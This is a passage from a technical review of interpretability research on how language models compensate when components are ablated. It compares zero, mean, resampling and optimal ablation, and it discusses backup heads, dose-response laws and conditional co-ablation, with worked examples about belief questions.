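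Some apparent repair may have no function. Rushing and Nanda first believed that self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds when they saw how much repair normalisation could produce. They suspect that more of what researchers now count as repair will turn out to be a side effect of pushing the network outside its normal range. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives a partial reply from an image model. It compares ablations with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the removed block computed. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance, which would not happen if the network were merely reacting to being disturbed. Whether language models would give the same result is an open question.

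In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, using attention layers but no MLP layers. The training data were intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Garg and Beck then deleted or replaced some of the numbers and tested whether the models could predict the next one. With 40% of the numbers corrupted, the ten-layer model was still right about half the time. A network can therefore tolerate damaged inputs without having trained on them. This weakens the assumption behind both dropout explanations, that a network has to be trained with damage to tolerate it.

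Recovery from corrupted inputs is at best indirect evidence about self-repair, and Garg and Beck treat the two as related but distinct. A corrupted sequence still contains many intact numbers from which the model can work out the rule, whereas an ablation may remove the only component that had computed something. When they removed half or more of the heads in one layer, up to all eight, the model recovered from corruption almost as well as before. However, they averaged this result over layers, which could hide a single layer that matters a great deal. Further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted made the same model more robust, so that it could tolerate 90% corruption before its accuracy fell to one half. Breakage during training could therefore add to a robustness that the network would have developed anyway.

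## What zero, mean and resampling ablation each remove

The amount of repair an experimenter measures also depends on what replaces the removed output, and the early studies of self-repair used different replacements. Wang and colleagues used averages, McGrath and colleagues used outputs from other prompts in the same task, and Rushing and Nanda mostly used outputs from unrelated text.

### The methods and their variants

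Write $h(x)$ for a head's output on prompt $x$, and $\tilde h$ for the value that replaces it. Zero ablation sets $\tilde h = 0$. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, $D$:

$$\tilde h = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[h(x')].$$

Resampling ablation draws a prompt $x'$ from $D$ at random and uses the head's output on that prompt:

$$\tilde h = h(x'), \qquad x' \sim D.$$

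Mean ablation replaces an activation with the same value on every test prompt. With resampling, the replacement value changes with each draw, so researchers average the results over many draws.

Mean and resampling ablation both depend on the reference set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these methods delete only the information that varies across the set and keep whatever is constant. They consider this an advantage because it lets a researcher isolate a narrow task. For instance, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which removes the names and leaves the grammar. Zero ablation removes everything, including the constant information. Miller and colleagues also repeat Wang and colleagues' objection that zero is an arbitrary point. If a head's output is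 far from zero on every prompt, zero is an unusual value for it rather than a neutral one.

Resampling can also use a partner prompt that the researcher writes to match $x$. If the partner reverses the information of interest, this is an interchange intervention. If the partner omits that information, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the method counterfactual ablation. They describe zero ablation, mean ablation and random resampling as total ablation because the replacement does not depend on $x$. A matched replacement is only partial because the partner shares most of its words with $x$, so the head's output on it can still carry information about $x$.

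### A head with three parts

We can compare the methods using a hypothetical attention head that is active in stories like the one about Tom's keys and almost inactive outside stories. Its output has three parts, each in its own direction in the residual stream. The first is a constant 2. The second gives the object's location, +1 for the drawer and −1 for the bowl. The third gives the character's belief about the location in the same code. The keys are in the drawer but Tom thinks they are in the bowl, so the head's output is (2, +1, −1).

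| Replacement | Constant | Location | Belief | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +1 | −1 | |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | Deletes all three parts |
| Mean over a balanced set of stories | 2 | 0 | 0 | Keeps the constant, deletes location and belief |
| Mean over stories with the same facts as Tom's | 2 | +1 | −1 | Deletes nothing |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Deletes nearly everything |
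| Random story: keys in the bowl, character knows it | 2 | −1 | −1 | Falsifies location, leaves belief intact by chance |
| Matched story: Tom watches Mia move the keys | 2 | +1 | +1 | Keeps location, falsifies belief |
| Matched story: no mention of whether Tom saw it | 2 | +1 | 0 | Keeps location, deletes belief |

An ablation can delete the information a head supplied, so the rest of the network has to work without it, or replace that information with a wrong signal that may also contradict the signals from other components. Li and Janson call the second kind of damage spoofing. It can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or produce a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Even the balanced mean carries some of this risk, because no real story puts the keys halfway between the bowl and the drawer, so the head never produces (2, 0, 0) on its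 own.

The choice of replacement also affects how selective the head appears, even when nothing compensates for the ablation. Suppose a researcher asks where Tom will look and where the keys really are. Replacing the head's output with zeros or the balanced mean removes information that both questions need, so the head seems to serve story comprehension in general. Replacing it with the output from the matched story, in which Tom watches the move, changes only the information about his belief, so the same head looks like a belief head. If later components also rely on the constant, zeroing may hurt every question about the story, including the control questions.

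### Rescaling under the three methods

Zeroing also disturbs the final normalisation more than the other methods. In the invented head, the intact output has a squared length of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The balanced mean reduces it to 4, and zeroing reduces it to 0. An output resampled from another story also has a squared length of 6, but it points in a different direction, so it may align less with the other components' outputs.

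Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating the last-layer head in Pythia-160M changed the scale factor on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. The ratio of the scale factor before ablation to the one after was above 1 in 90.66% of cases with resampling ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Zeroing another head in the same layer could even raise the logit of the correct token, although the head had been supporting that token. In this model, only normalisation can respond to the removal of a last-layer head, so the rescaling must have outweighed the loss. A small change in scale is enough. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.2 of it, and rescaling multiplies the remainder by 1.05. The logit then rises to 9.8 × 1.05 = 10.29, and the head would look harmful if judged by that logit alone.

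For one head in GPT-2 small, though, zero, mean and resampling ablation changed the scale factor by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda still advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the scale factor at its value in the intact model during the ablation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues compared all of these methods on a single scale. They gave four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, short factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They kept the pairs that each model judged correctly, 478 to 598 per model, and measured the margin between the logits for "true" and "false".

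In each model they found one or two MLP neurons that carried much of the verdict. Giving these core neurons the activity they had on the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the total margin. Write $a(x)$ for a core neuron's activity on a statement and $a(x')$ for its activity on the partner. The midpoint and the contrast of the pair are

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

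The midpoint is what the two statements have in common and the contrast is what distinguishes them. If an experimenter sets the neuron to any value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged at $a(x)$. A dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value, which completely reverses the signal. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer pushes toward either verdict. A dose below −1 moves the neuron past the partner's value, and a dose above +1 exaggerates the original signal.

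Ahmad and colleagues then asked how later components respond to different doses. They did not measure whole heads and layers but what they call directions, which are single neurons or similarly small units that always write along the same vector. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a later direction's activity with its activity on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. During this measurement the core on the partner statement received the mirror-image value, on the other side of the midpoint. The fall in the margin is the direction's contribution, $E_r$, and it turned out to be close to a straight line:

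$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Under the affine law, a direction's contribution to the margin is a straight-line function of the core's signal. The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly it responds to the core. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, so its contribution falls when the signal weakens. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and its contribution rises when the signal weakens. By the fitted line, the strongest counterweight in the Qwen model lowers the margin by about 2.9 logits in the intact run, 1.8 when the core is neutral and 0.6 when the core is fully reversed. An ordinary ablation study would count part of this change as self-repair.

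The straight line is evidence against a switch. If the component switched on only when the signal disappeared, its response would stay flat at first and then rise. Earlier studies compared an intact run with one ablated run, so they couldn't distinguish a switch from a proportional response, because any two points fit a line.

Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and these comprised 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model.

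Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, about seven times the next largest. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, which is the other head that suppresses names, had a curved response, but it became straight when they fixed the copy-suppression head along with the core.

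### How far the affine law goes

These results support a proportional response within the range that Ahmad and colleagues tested. They give weaker support to the claim that self-repair is the release of an existing opposition, because a counterweight is defined only by its slope. One counterweight in a Mistral attention head adds about 0.2 logits to the correct verdict in the intact run and about 0.4 when the core is reversed. Because it helps in both runs, its response looks more like takeover than released suppression. A researcher needs the intercept as well as the slope to distinguish them.

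The law is also limited to doses between −1 and +1, which correspond to activity levels that the pair of statements produces naturally. Beyond a full reversal, the response levels off and the lines usually predict too large a response. The law is approximate even within its range, since a curve through the same three points predicted the responses to the new doses better than the line did.

The main experiments cover one task, with the answer read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the directions because their weights point towards words such as "true", "false" and "lie", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about components in general. The GPT-2 result depends partly on including the intact run in the fit. Without it, two of the later heads fail the test, and a head that the core cannot reach passes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some component could be inactive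 in the intact model and respond only to ablation. They found no clear case of this, but their results don't rule it out elsewhere.

### The doses that standard methods give

Zero ablation sets $v = 0$, so the dose is $2m/\Delta$. This is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the activations of neurons specialised for their task are rarely zero.

Mean ablation gives a dose of $2(m - \bar a)/\Delta$, where $m$ is the pair's midpoint, $\Delta$ is its contrast and $\bar a$ is the average over the reference set. If a fraction $q$ of that set belongs to the same class as the test prompt, the dose averages $2q - 1$ over many pairs. A balanced set has $q = ½$ and an average dose of zero, but single pairs can still be far from zero. When the contrast is small, even a slight difference between $m$ and $\bar a$ produces a large dose, and doses in the data reached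 5.1 in absolute value. In GPT-2, mean ablation of either core name mover was neutral for the typical pair, but the dose fell outside the range of −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for one of them and 8% for the other.

When resampling draws from a balanced set of task prompts, the donor prompt is equally likely to come from the same class or the opposite class. A same-class donor gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while an opposite-class donor gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. The average dose is near zero, although hardly any single run has a dose near zero. If the donors instead come from unrelated text on which the neuron is usually near zero, resampling amounts to zero ablation with some noise added.

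Differences in dose, meaning how far an ablation shifts the core, may explain some of the variation in self-repair between tokens. If a counterweight has a slope of −0.3, setting the core to the midpoint raises the counterweight's contribution by 0.3 and a full reversal raises it by 0.6, so repair doubles although the network is the same. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the apparent noise under random donors may be such variation in dose, but they did not test this on the heads and tokens that Rushing and Nanda used.

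### A neuron that reads 5 and 3

The formula shows how a replacement value can favour one condition over another. The following neuron is an invented illustration, since Ahmad and colleagues tested true/false verdicts and not belief stories. It reads 5 when Tom misses the move and has a false belief, and 3 when he watches the move and has a true one. The midpoint is 4. The contrast is 3 − 5 = −2 for the false-belief story and 5 − 3 = +2 for the true-belief story. Zeroing the neuron gives

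$$\lambda_{\text{false belief}} = \frac{2(4 - 0)}{-2} = -4, \qquad \lambda_{\text{true belief}} = \frac{2(4 - 0)}{2} = +4.$$

Replacing the neuron's value with 0 moves it from 5 to 0 in the false-belief story, past the true-belief value of 3. In the true-belief story, the same replacement moves it from 3 to 0, further from the false-belief value of 5. In both stories, any component that reads this neuron now receives a value that corresponds to an extreme case of true belief.

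Suppose the neuron adds $v - 4$ to the logit of "bowl" relative to "drawer". The correct answer is "bowl" if Tom missed the move and "drawer" if he saw it, so in the intact model the neuron adds 1 to the correct margin in both stories. Other components add 2, so both margins are 3. With these numbers, the margin is always 2 plus the dose.

| Replacement | Value | Dose, false belief | Margin, false belief | Dose, true belief | Margin, true belief |
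|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 3 | +1 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| Mean of equally many stories of each kind | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean with 5% false-belief stories | 3.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | +0.9 | 2.9 |
| Value from the matched story | 3 or 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Zeros | 0 | −4 | −2 | +4 | 6 |

The neuron contributes equally to both stories, as shown by the loss of 1 on each under balanced-mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the model answers the false-belief question wrongly and the true-belief question more confidently than before. A researcher who reports accuracy would find that false-belief performance fell sharply and true-belief performance did not fall. If the neuron's activation were 3 for false beliefs and 5 for true ones, the same experiment would suggest a selective loss of true-belief reasoning.

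Fixing the neuron's value removes its information about the two stories, but can also add a bias towards one answer. Here zeroing lowers the score of "bowl" by 4 in both stories, compared with a neutral neuron. Averaging the margins over the two conditions cancels this bias, since the average of −2 and 6 is 2, the same as under the balanced mean. The bias does not cancel in accuracy, and it doubles in the difference between conditions that a claim of selective impairment relies on.

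Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem when the mean comes from ordinary text. Suppose that 5% of the reference set consists of false-belief stories, on which the neuron's activation is 5, and that its activation is 3 on everything else, including true-belief stories. The mean is then 3.1. Ablation brings the activation in a false-belief story close to its true-belief value and barely changes it in a true-belief story, with doses of −1.9 and +0.1. Both doses lie within the range where the affine law has held. But most ordinary text isn't a story about beliefs. If the neuron's activation on such text is usually 0.2, the mean will be close to that, the doses will be about −4.8 and −2.8, and mean ablation will be little better than zeroing.

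The table probably exaggerates the effect of zeros, because a dose of 4 is far outside that range and later components may level off well before the margin changes by 5. The direction of the bias does not depend on its exact size, but does depend on the neuron's resting level. If the neuron's activations were +1 and −1, zero would be the midpoint and the best choice. So we cannot assume in advance that zeroing favours either false-belief or true-belief stories. Theory-of-mind studies that zero selected units could check this by reporting the units' average activity in each condition.

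### How much published results depend on the method

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that the choice of method can affect findings. They did the reverse of an ablation. They damaged the prompt, restored one part of the model to its value on the undamaged prompt, and measured how much this recovered the original answer. They damaged the prompt either by adding random noise to the vectors for the key words or by swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum".

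On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the MLP layers there are especially important for recalling facts. With swapped words, the peak was hardly visible. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the two methods gave different sets of important heads. Noise also made a first-layer head that detects repeated names look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

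Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model internal inputs that never occur in normal use, so they recommend swapping words instead. They also recommend measuring the margin rather than the probability of the correct answer, because the probability can miss components that lower performance. However, they do not claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapped words produced a sharper peak than noise did.

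A circuit is a subset of components thought to account for the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything else and checking how much of the margin remains. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated all token positions or only some, and in whether they replaced a component's whole output or only what it sends to a particular later component. This last choice matters for self-repair because replacing a whole output exposes every later component to the change, so more of them can respond.

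They re-tested three published circuits and found that the scores were highly sensitive to such details. They conclude that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, because different ablations require the circuit to do different things. Replacing the invented head's output with its mean over stories keeps the constant of 2 in place, so the circuit doesn't need to supply it. If the output is set to zero instead, a circuit without this head also has to work without the constant.

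### Optimal ablation

If every replacement does some damage of its own, one could look for the value that does the least. This is Li and Janson's proposal. They choose the constant $a^*$ for which the ablated model's predictions stay as close as possible to the intact model's, on average over the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(x, a)$ is its prediction with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between them. No closed formula gives $a^*$, so it is approximated by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent.

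The optimal constant never does more damage on average than zeros, the mean or random resampling. Zeros and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. Random resampling draws from many constants, and its average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best of them. Since none of these replacements carries information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the damage beyond what the optimal constant causes to spoofing.

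By this measure, most of the damage that standard ablations record comes from spoofing, where the inserted value misleads the rest of the model. Every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small was ablated in turn on the IOI task. For the median component, the optimal constant, chosen to minimize the loss, did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as random resampling, and 33.0% as much as the mean. Optimal ablation's ranking of components by importance was also the closest to the ranking from matched prompts, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeros. This makes it useful for tasks where a matched prompt is hard to write.

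*MIB (2025)*, a later benchmark for interpretability methods, changes the definition slightly. It trains the constant to make the task's correct answers likely, whereas Li and Janson train it to preserve the model's own predictions. These aims differ when the intact model makes mistakes, because under MIB's definition a constant that corrects some of them would count as better than one that reproduces them.

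The choice of data for fitting the constant remains a problem for claims of selective impairment. In the earlier example, the neuron's activation is 5 on false-belief stories and 3 on true-belief stories. If a researcher fits a separate constant for each condition, each constant equals the activation it replaces, so the ablation changes nothing and the neuron appears useless. Fitting one constant on equally many stories of both kinds gives 4 and reveals the loss of 1 on each.

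Optimal ablation doesn't remove compensation either. Later components still respond during the search, so values that make them compensate more score better. The method suits Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without the component, but it doesn't measure how much the component contributes when it is present.

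## How compensation hides a real deficit

Suppose that one attention head carries information about where Tom thinks his keys are. On the question of where he will look first, the margin between "bowl" and "drawer" is 2.0, and this head contributes 1.5 of it. A researcher ablates the head, using a replacement value that favours neither answer. Later heads respond and restore 1.3, so the new margin is

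$$2.0 - 1.5 + 1.3 = 1.8.$$

The odds in favour of "bowl" fall from about 7.4:1 to about 6:1. If no later head had responded, the margin would have been 0.5 and the odds about 1.6:1. "Bowl" is still the more likely answer in both cases, so a researcher who only counts correct answers sees no change on this item.

A whole test is more sensitive than a single item, because some items have margins close to zero. Suppose the margins of many false-belief items are normally distributed with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0, and the ablation shifts them all equally. The intact model gets 97.7% right. Without compensation, accuracy would drop to 69.1%, which would be easy to notice. With compensation, it drops to 96.4%, a loss of about one item on a 100-item test.

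The head contributes nothing to false-photograph questions, so accuracy on those also stays the same. The researcher finds no loss on either task and concludes that the head is not involved in belief. But the head supplied three quarters of the margin on belief questions and none on photograph questions, which is the selective pattern the researcher was looking for.

### The name movers and their backups

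Researchers have measured a case like this in more detail for the IOI task than for beliefs. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had first found backup heads. They measured each head's direct contribution to the margin between the two names before and after setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero. The figures are averages over four samples of 96 prompts.

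| | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions don't add up to the margin because MLP layers also contribute a little. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by only about a ninth of what they had contributed. Gong and colleagues attribute the compensation to the eight backup heads, whose contribution tripled. But by their figures, the contribution of the other 133 heads shifted by just as much. Those include the two heads that suppress the predicted name, so some of the shift probably comes from weaker suppression, though the paper doesn't break it down.

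They also compared removing heads one at a time with removing them together.

| Heads removed | Separate losses, summed | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate losses, whereas for random sets of the same size the actual and expected damage are roughly equal. Removing either group does more damage when the other is already gone. For the backups, the damage rises from 0.30 to 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, and for the name movers it rises from 0.28 to 1.00. A researcher who removed only one group, whichever it was, would therefore call it minor.

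Even a loss of 1.00 is far below the 2.52 that the name movers contributed, so the rest of the network was still compensating for much of their absence. Accuracy was even less sensitive to the damage. With all eleven heads ablated, the model still answered 71.4% of the prompts correctly.

### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

The usual ways of scoring heads in an intact model can miss the backups that researchers would need to ablate along with the primary heads. Researchers usually score a head by how active it is, by how much the output changes when they ablate it alone, or by a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the head's activity changed slightly. Gong and colleagues prove that all three scores can be identical for a backup and for a head that does nothing.

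Their construction is simple enough to write out for the margin:

$$M = M_0 + w\,[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,].$$

Here $q$ is 1 when the primary head is present and 0 when it is removed, and $b$ is the backup's activity, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. A third, irrelevant head is also active but doesn't appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $b$, so ablating the backup changes nothing and its gradient, $w(1-q)$, is zero. Ablating the irrelevant head also changes nothing, and its gradient is also zero. Once the primary head is gone, the bracket equals $b$, so ablating the backup lowers the formula's value by $w$, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

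This proof shows that such a pair of heads can exist, but not that real heads are like this. The IOI backups weren't perfectly dormant, since they added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. The proof also covers only information about one head at a time. Some of the results below suggest that its conclusion doesn't always hold for information about how heads relate to each other.

### Scoring heads after the removal

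The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads already removed. Write $S$ for the primary heads, $u$ for the candidate and $\ell$ for the logits. The two effects are

$$v_u = \ell_{\text{intact}} - \ell_{u\ \text{removed}}, \qquad v_{u|S} = \ell_{S\ \text{removed}} - \ell_{S\ \text{and}\ u\ \text{removed}}.$$

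Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. To reduce it to one number, they take the variance of the changes, weighting each token by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, and average over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(v_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(v_u).$$

In this formula, $\bar v$ is the average change, computed with the same weights. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero. A head that was equally important before and after the removal also scores zero.

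If the later heads in the example of Tom's keys contribute nothing until the belief head is gone, ablating them alone causes no loss, but ablating them after the belief head causes a loss of 1.3. That is the joint loss of 1.5 minus the separate losses of 0.2 for the belief head and 0 for the later heads. With several primary heads, some effects may appear only when three or more particular heads are missing. Gong and colleagues prove that $v_{u|S} - v_u$ is the sum of the interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed heads. The method therefore needs only 283 ablated runs for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, while testing every set of three among the model's 144 heads would take 487,344.

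They judged the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their score reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating each head alone in the intact model and 0.665 for the best gradient method in that model. Measuring importance only after the removal gave 0.758, because heads that were important all along also rank high on that measure. Their score stayed high when they used means (0.974) or resampled outputs (0.961) instead of zeros. Because only eight of the 141 heads were documented backups, the AUC can be high even when many of the top-ranked heads are not backups. Four of the documented backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty.

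The ranking depended on which heads were missing, not merely on how badly the model was disturbed. To test whether any sufficiently harmful ablation would bring out the same heads, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, disturbance of the output and depth. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

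The main test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, and the new score does much the same thing. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to build a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five were documented backups. The AUC for detecting the five heads was 0.983 with the conditional score and 0.444 with single ablation.

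Two measures taken in the intact model did about as well on the original eight. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96. The second measure requires knowing how a name mover behaves, and researchers are unlikely to know that much about a belief head in advance.

A high score means that removing the head now changes the output more, in any direction, so it doesn't show that the head supports the right answer. For each of the documented backups, less than 1% of the measured change lay in the difference between the two names. The freezing test connects the ranking to the margin. With the name movers removed, Gong and colleagues held eight further heads at their intact outputs so that they could not respond. Freezing the documented backups lowered the margin by another 0.57,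 compared with 0.90 for the eight highest-scoring heads and 0.27 for eight random heads, with wide variation between samples. However, freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. The freezing test can confirm that a set of heads takes part in the repair, but a large loss doesn't prove that the set is the right one.

The evidence that the conditional score predicts which heads compensate is weaker outside this one circuit. Four groups of heads were removed from GPT-2 small, each on three kinds of prompt, and each remaining head was frozen to measure how much of the repair it carried. The rank correlation between the score and the measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its mean was only +0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), which is too weak to predict which heads will compensate. In each of eight other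 models, after the main induction heads were removed, removing the ten highest-scoring heads did more damage than removing ten random ones. But averaged over model families, a gradient method that does not condition on the removal did slightly better than the conditional score.

The method also requires the researcher to specify which heads are primary, and a researcher whose ablation found nothing has no such set to start from. On the IOI task, part of the correct set was enough, but adding four unrelated heads lowered the AUC to 0.74.

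### OR-type redundancy

For values of 0 and 1, the bracket in the formula above is a logical OR, which equals 1 if the primary head, the backup, or both are present. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses circuits in these terms and distinguishes three ways components can feed a later one. With an AND gate, the later component needs all of its inputs. With an OR gate, any one input is enough. With what the paper calls an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. For two equal inputs, the idealised effects are as follows.

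| Gate | Loss from removing one input | Loss from removing both | Gain from restoring one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | All | None |
| OR | None | All | All |
| ADDER | Half | All | Half |

The last column describes restoring one component on an altered prompt, often called denoising, as Zhang and Nanda did. Restoring either input to an OR gate brings back the full effect.

A search that removes one connection at a time will keep only one input of an OR gate. Removing the first input changes nothing, so the search discards it as irrelevant. Removing the second then eliminates the whole effect, so the search keeps it. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search. A study that ablates each input separately and restores it before testing the next will miss both.

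Chen and colleagues propose searching by removal and by restoration and comparing the results. They assign a connection found only by restoration to an OR gate, one found only by removal to an AND gate, and one found by both to an ADDER. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, removing one connection of a supposed OR gate changed the output very little. This is partly true by construction, since the search put connections in that group when removing them singly did not matter. A more informative finding is that the inputs to an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same known function, while AND gates usually combined different functions, as one would expect if OR gates join interchangeable parts.

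Circuits that included the OR gates reproduced the model's output no better than ordinary circuits when run on their own. But removing the circuits with OR gates from the model reduced task performance more than removing ordinary ones, which is the comparison that matters for ablation studies.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports what looks like an extreme case. He trained ten small transformers, each with 16 heads and four MLP layers, to sort lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. He then selected components that had large gradients but seemed unimportant when ablated. Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them in a model together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one of the ten models, the separate ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint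 ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares the loss from ablating several components at once with 3.1 points, the average loss from ablating one. His counts suggest three or four attention heads per model, so the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that.

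This also isn't proof of compensation because Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in its place, and an all-or-nothing score can produce the same pattern when nothing compensates. For example, if a belief question has a margin of 2.0 and three heads independently contribute 0.9 each, removing any one of them leaves 1.1 and a correct answer, while removing all three leaves −0.7 and a wrong one. Accuracy is unaffected by each single removal and lost entirely when all three heads are removed, although the margin falls by exactly the sum of their separate contributions. The IOI result is better evidence because the excess damage appeared in the margin itself.

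### Whether the important parts still stand out

Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance, since repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Someone looking for a circuit only has to decide which components belong in it. If one head contributes 3.0 and most others less than 0.05, 80% repair still leaves a loss of 0.6, which is large enough to identify that head.

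The IOI figures support this up to a point. Removing one name mover lowered the margin by about 0.10 on average, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly chosen head. A careful researcher would probably still flag the name movers but misjudge their place in the circuit. In the same experiments, removing the earlier heads that help route the names to the final position lowered the margin by about 1.3, more than four times as much as removing the name movers together. Removing some random sets of three heads also lowered it as much as removing the name movers did.

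Rushing and Nanda themselves list exceptions. Repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts or with certain tools, and components of middling importance can be misclassified if some get more repair than others. Belief tests are narrow sets of prompts, often written from templates. Complete repair occurred in Gupta and colleagues' three smallest Pythia models, where removing the main retrieval heads slightly increased the margin.

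The reassurance was meant for circuit discovery, but a study of selective impairment usually starts with a chosen set of units and tests whether removing them lowers one score more than another. The belief head at the start of this section could still be the most important head after repair, because removing any other head has an effect smaller than 0.2. Even so, removing it would make the model fail only about one more item in a hundred, and the test would still come out negative.

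### Recruited backups and standing opposition

Another reply is that the small loss accurately reflects the head's contribution. If later heads were subtracting 1.3 in the intact model because the belief head was adding 1.5, then the belief head's net contribution was 0.2, and the ablation measured it correctly. Rushing and Nanda leave open whether a component with a large direct effect and complete repair is irrelevant or important but compensated for. The answer depends on what the later heads were doing before the ablation. The table gives the margin on the question about Tom's keys in two invented networks that produce the same result under ordinary ablation.

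| Condition | Later heads are backups | Later heads are suppressors |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Belief head removed | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Belief head removed, later heads frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later heads removed alone | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Both removed | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Freezing shows that the later heads responded, but it gives the same result in both networks. Removing the later heads distinguishes the networks. In the intact model, removing only the suppressors raises the margin because they were lowering it, while removing the idle backups has no effect. Once the belief head is removed, the answer stays correct only because of the backups, and the suppressors no longer have anything to suppress.

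Gong and colleagues describe the IOI heads as dormant backups that the removal activates. Ahmad and colleagues instead attribute the backup reported on this task to the release of a coupling that was active all along. On the removal test, the eight documented heads look like backups. Removing them alone lowered the margin by 0.30 instead of raising it, and removing them along with the name movers lowered it far more than removing the name movers alone.

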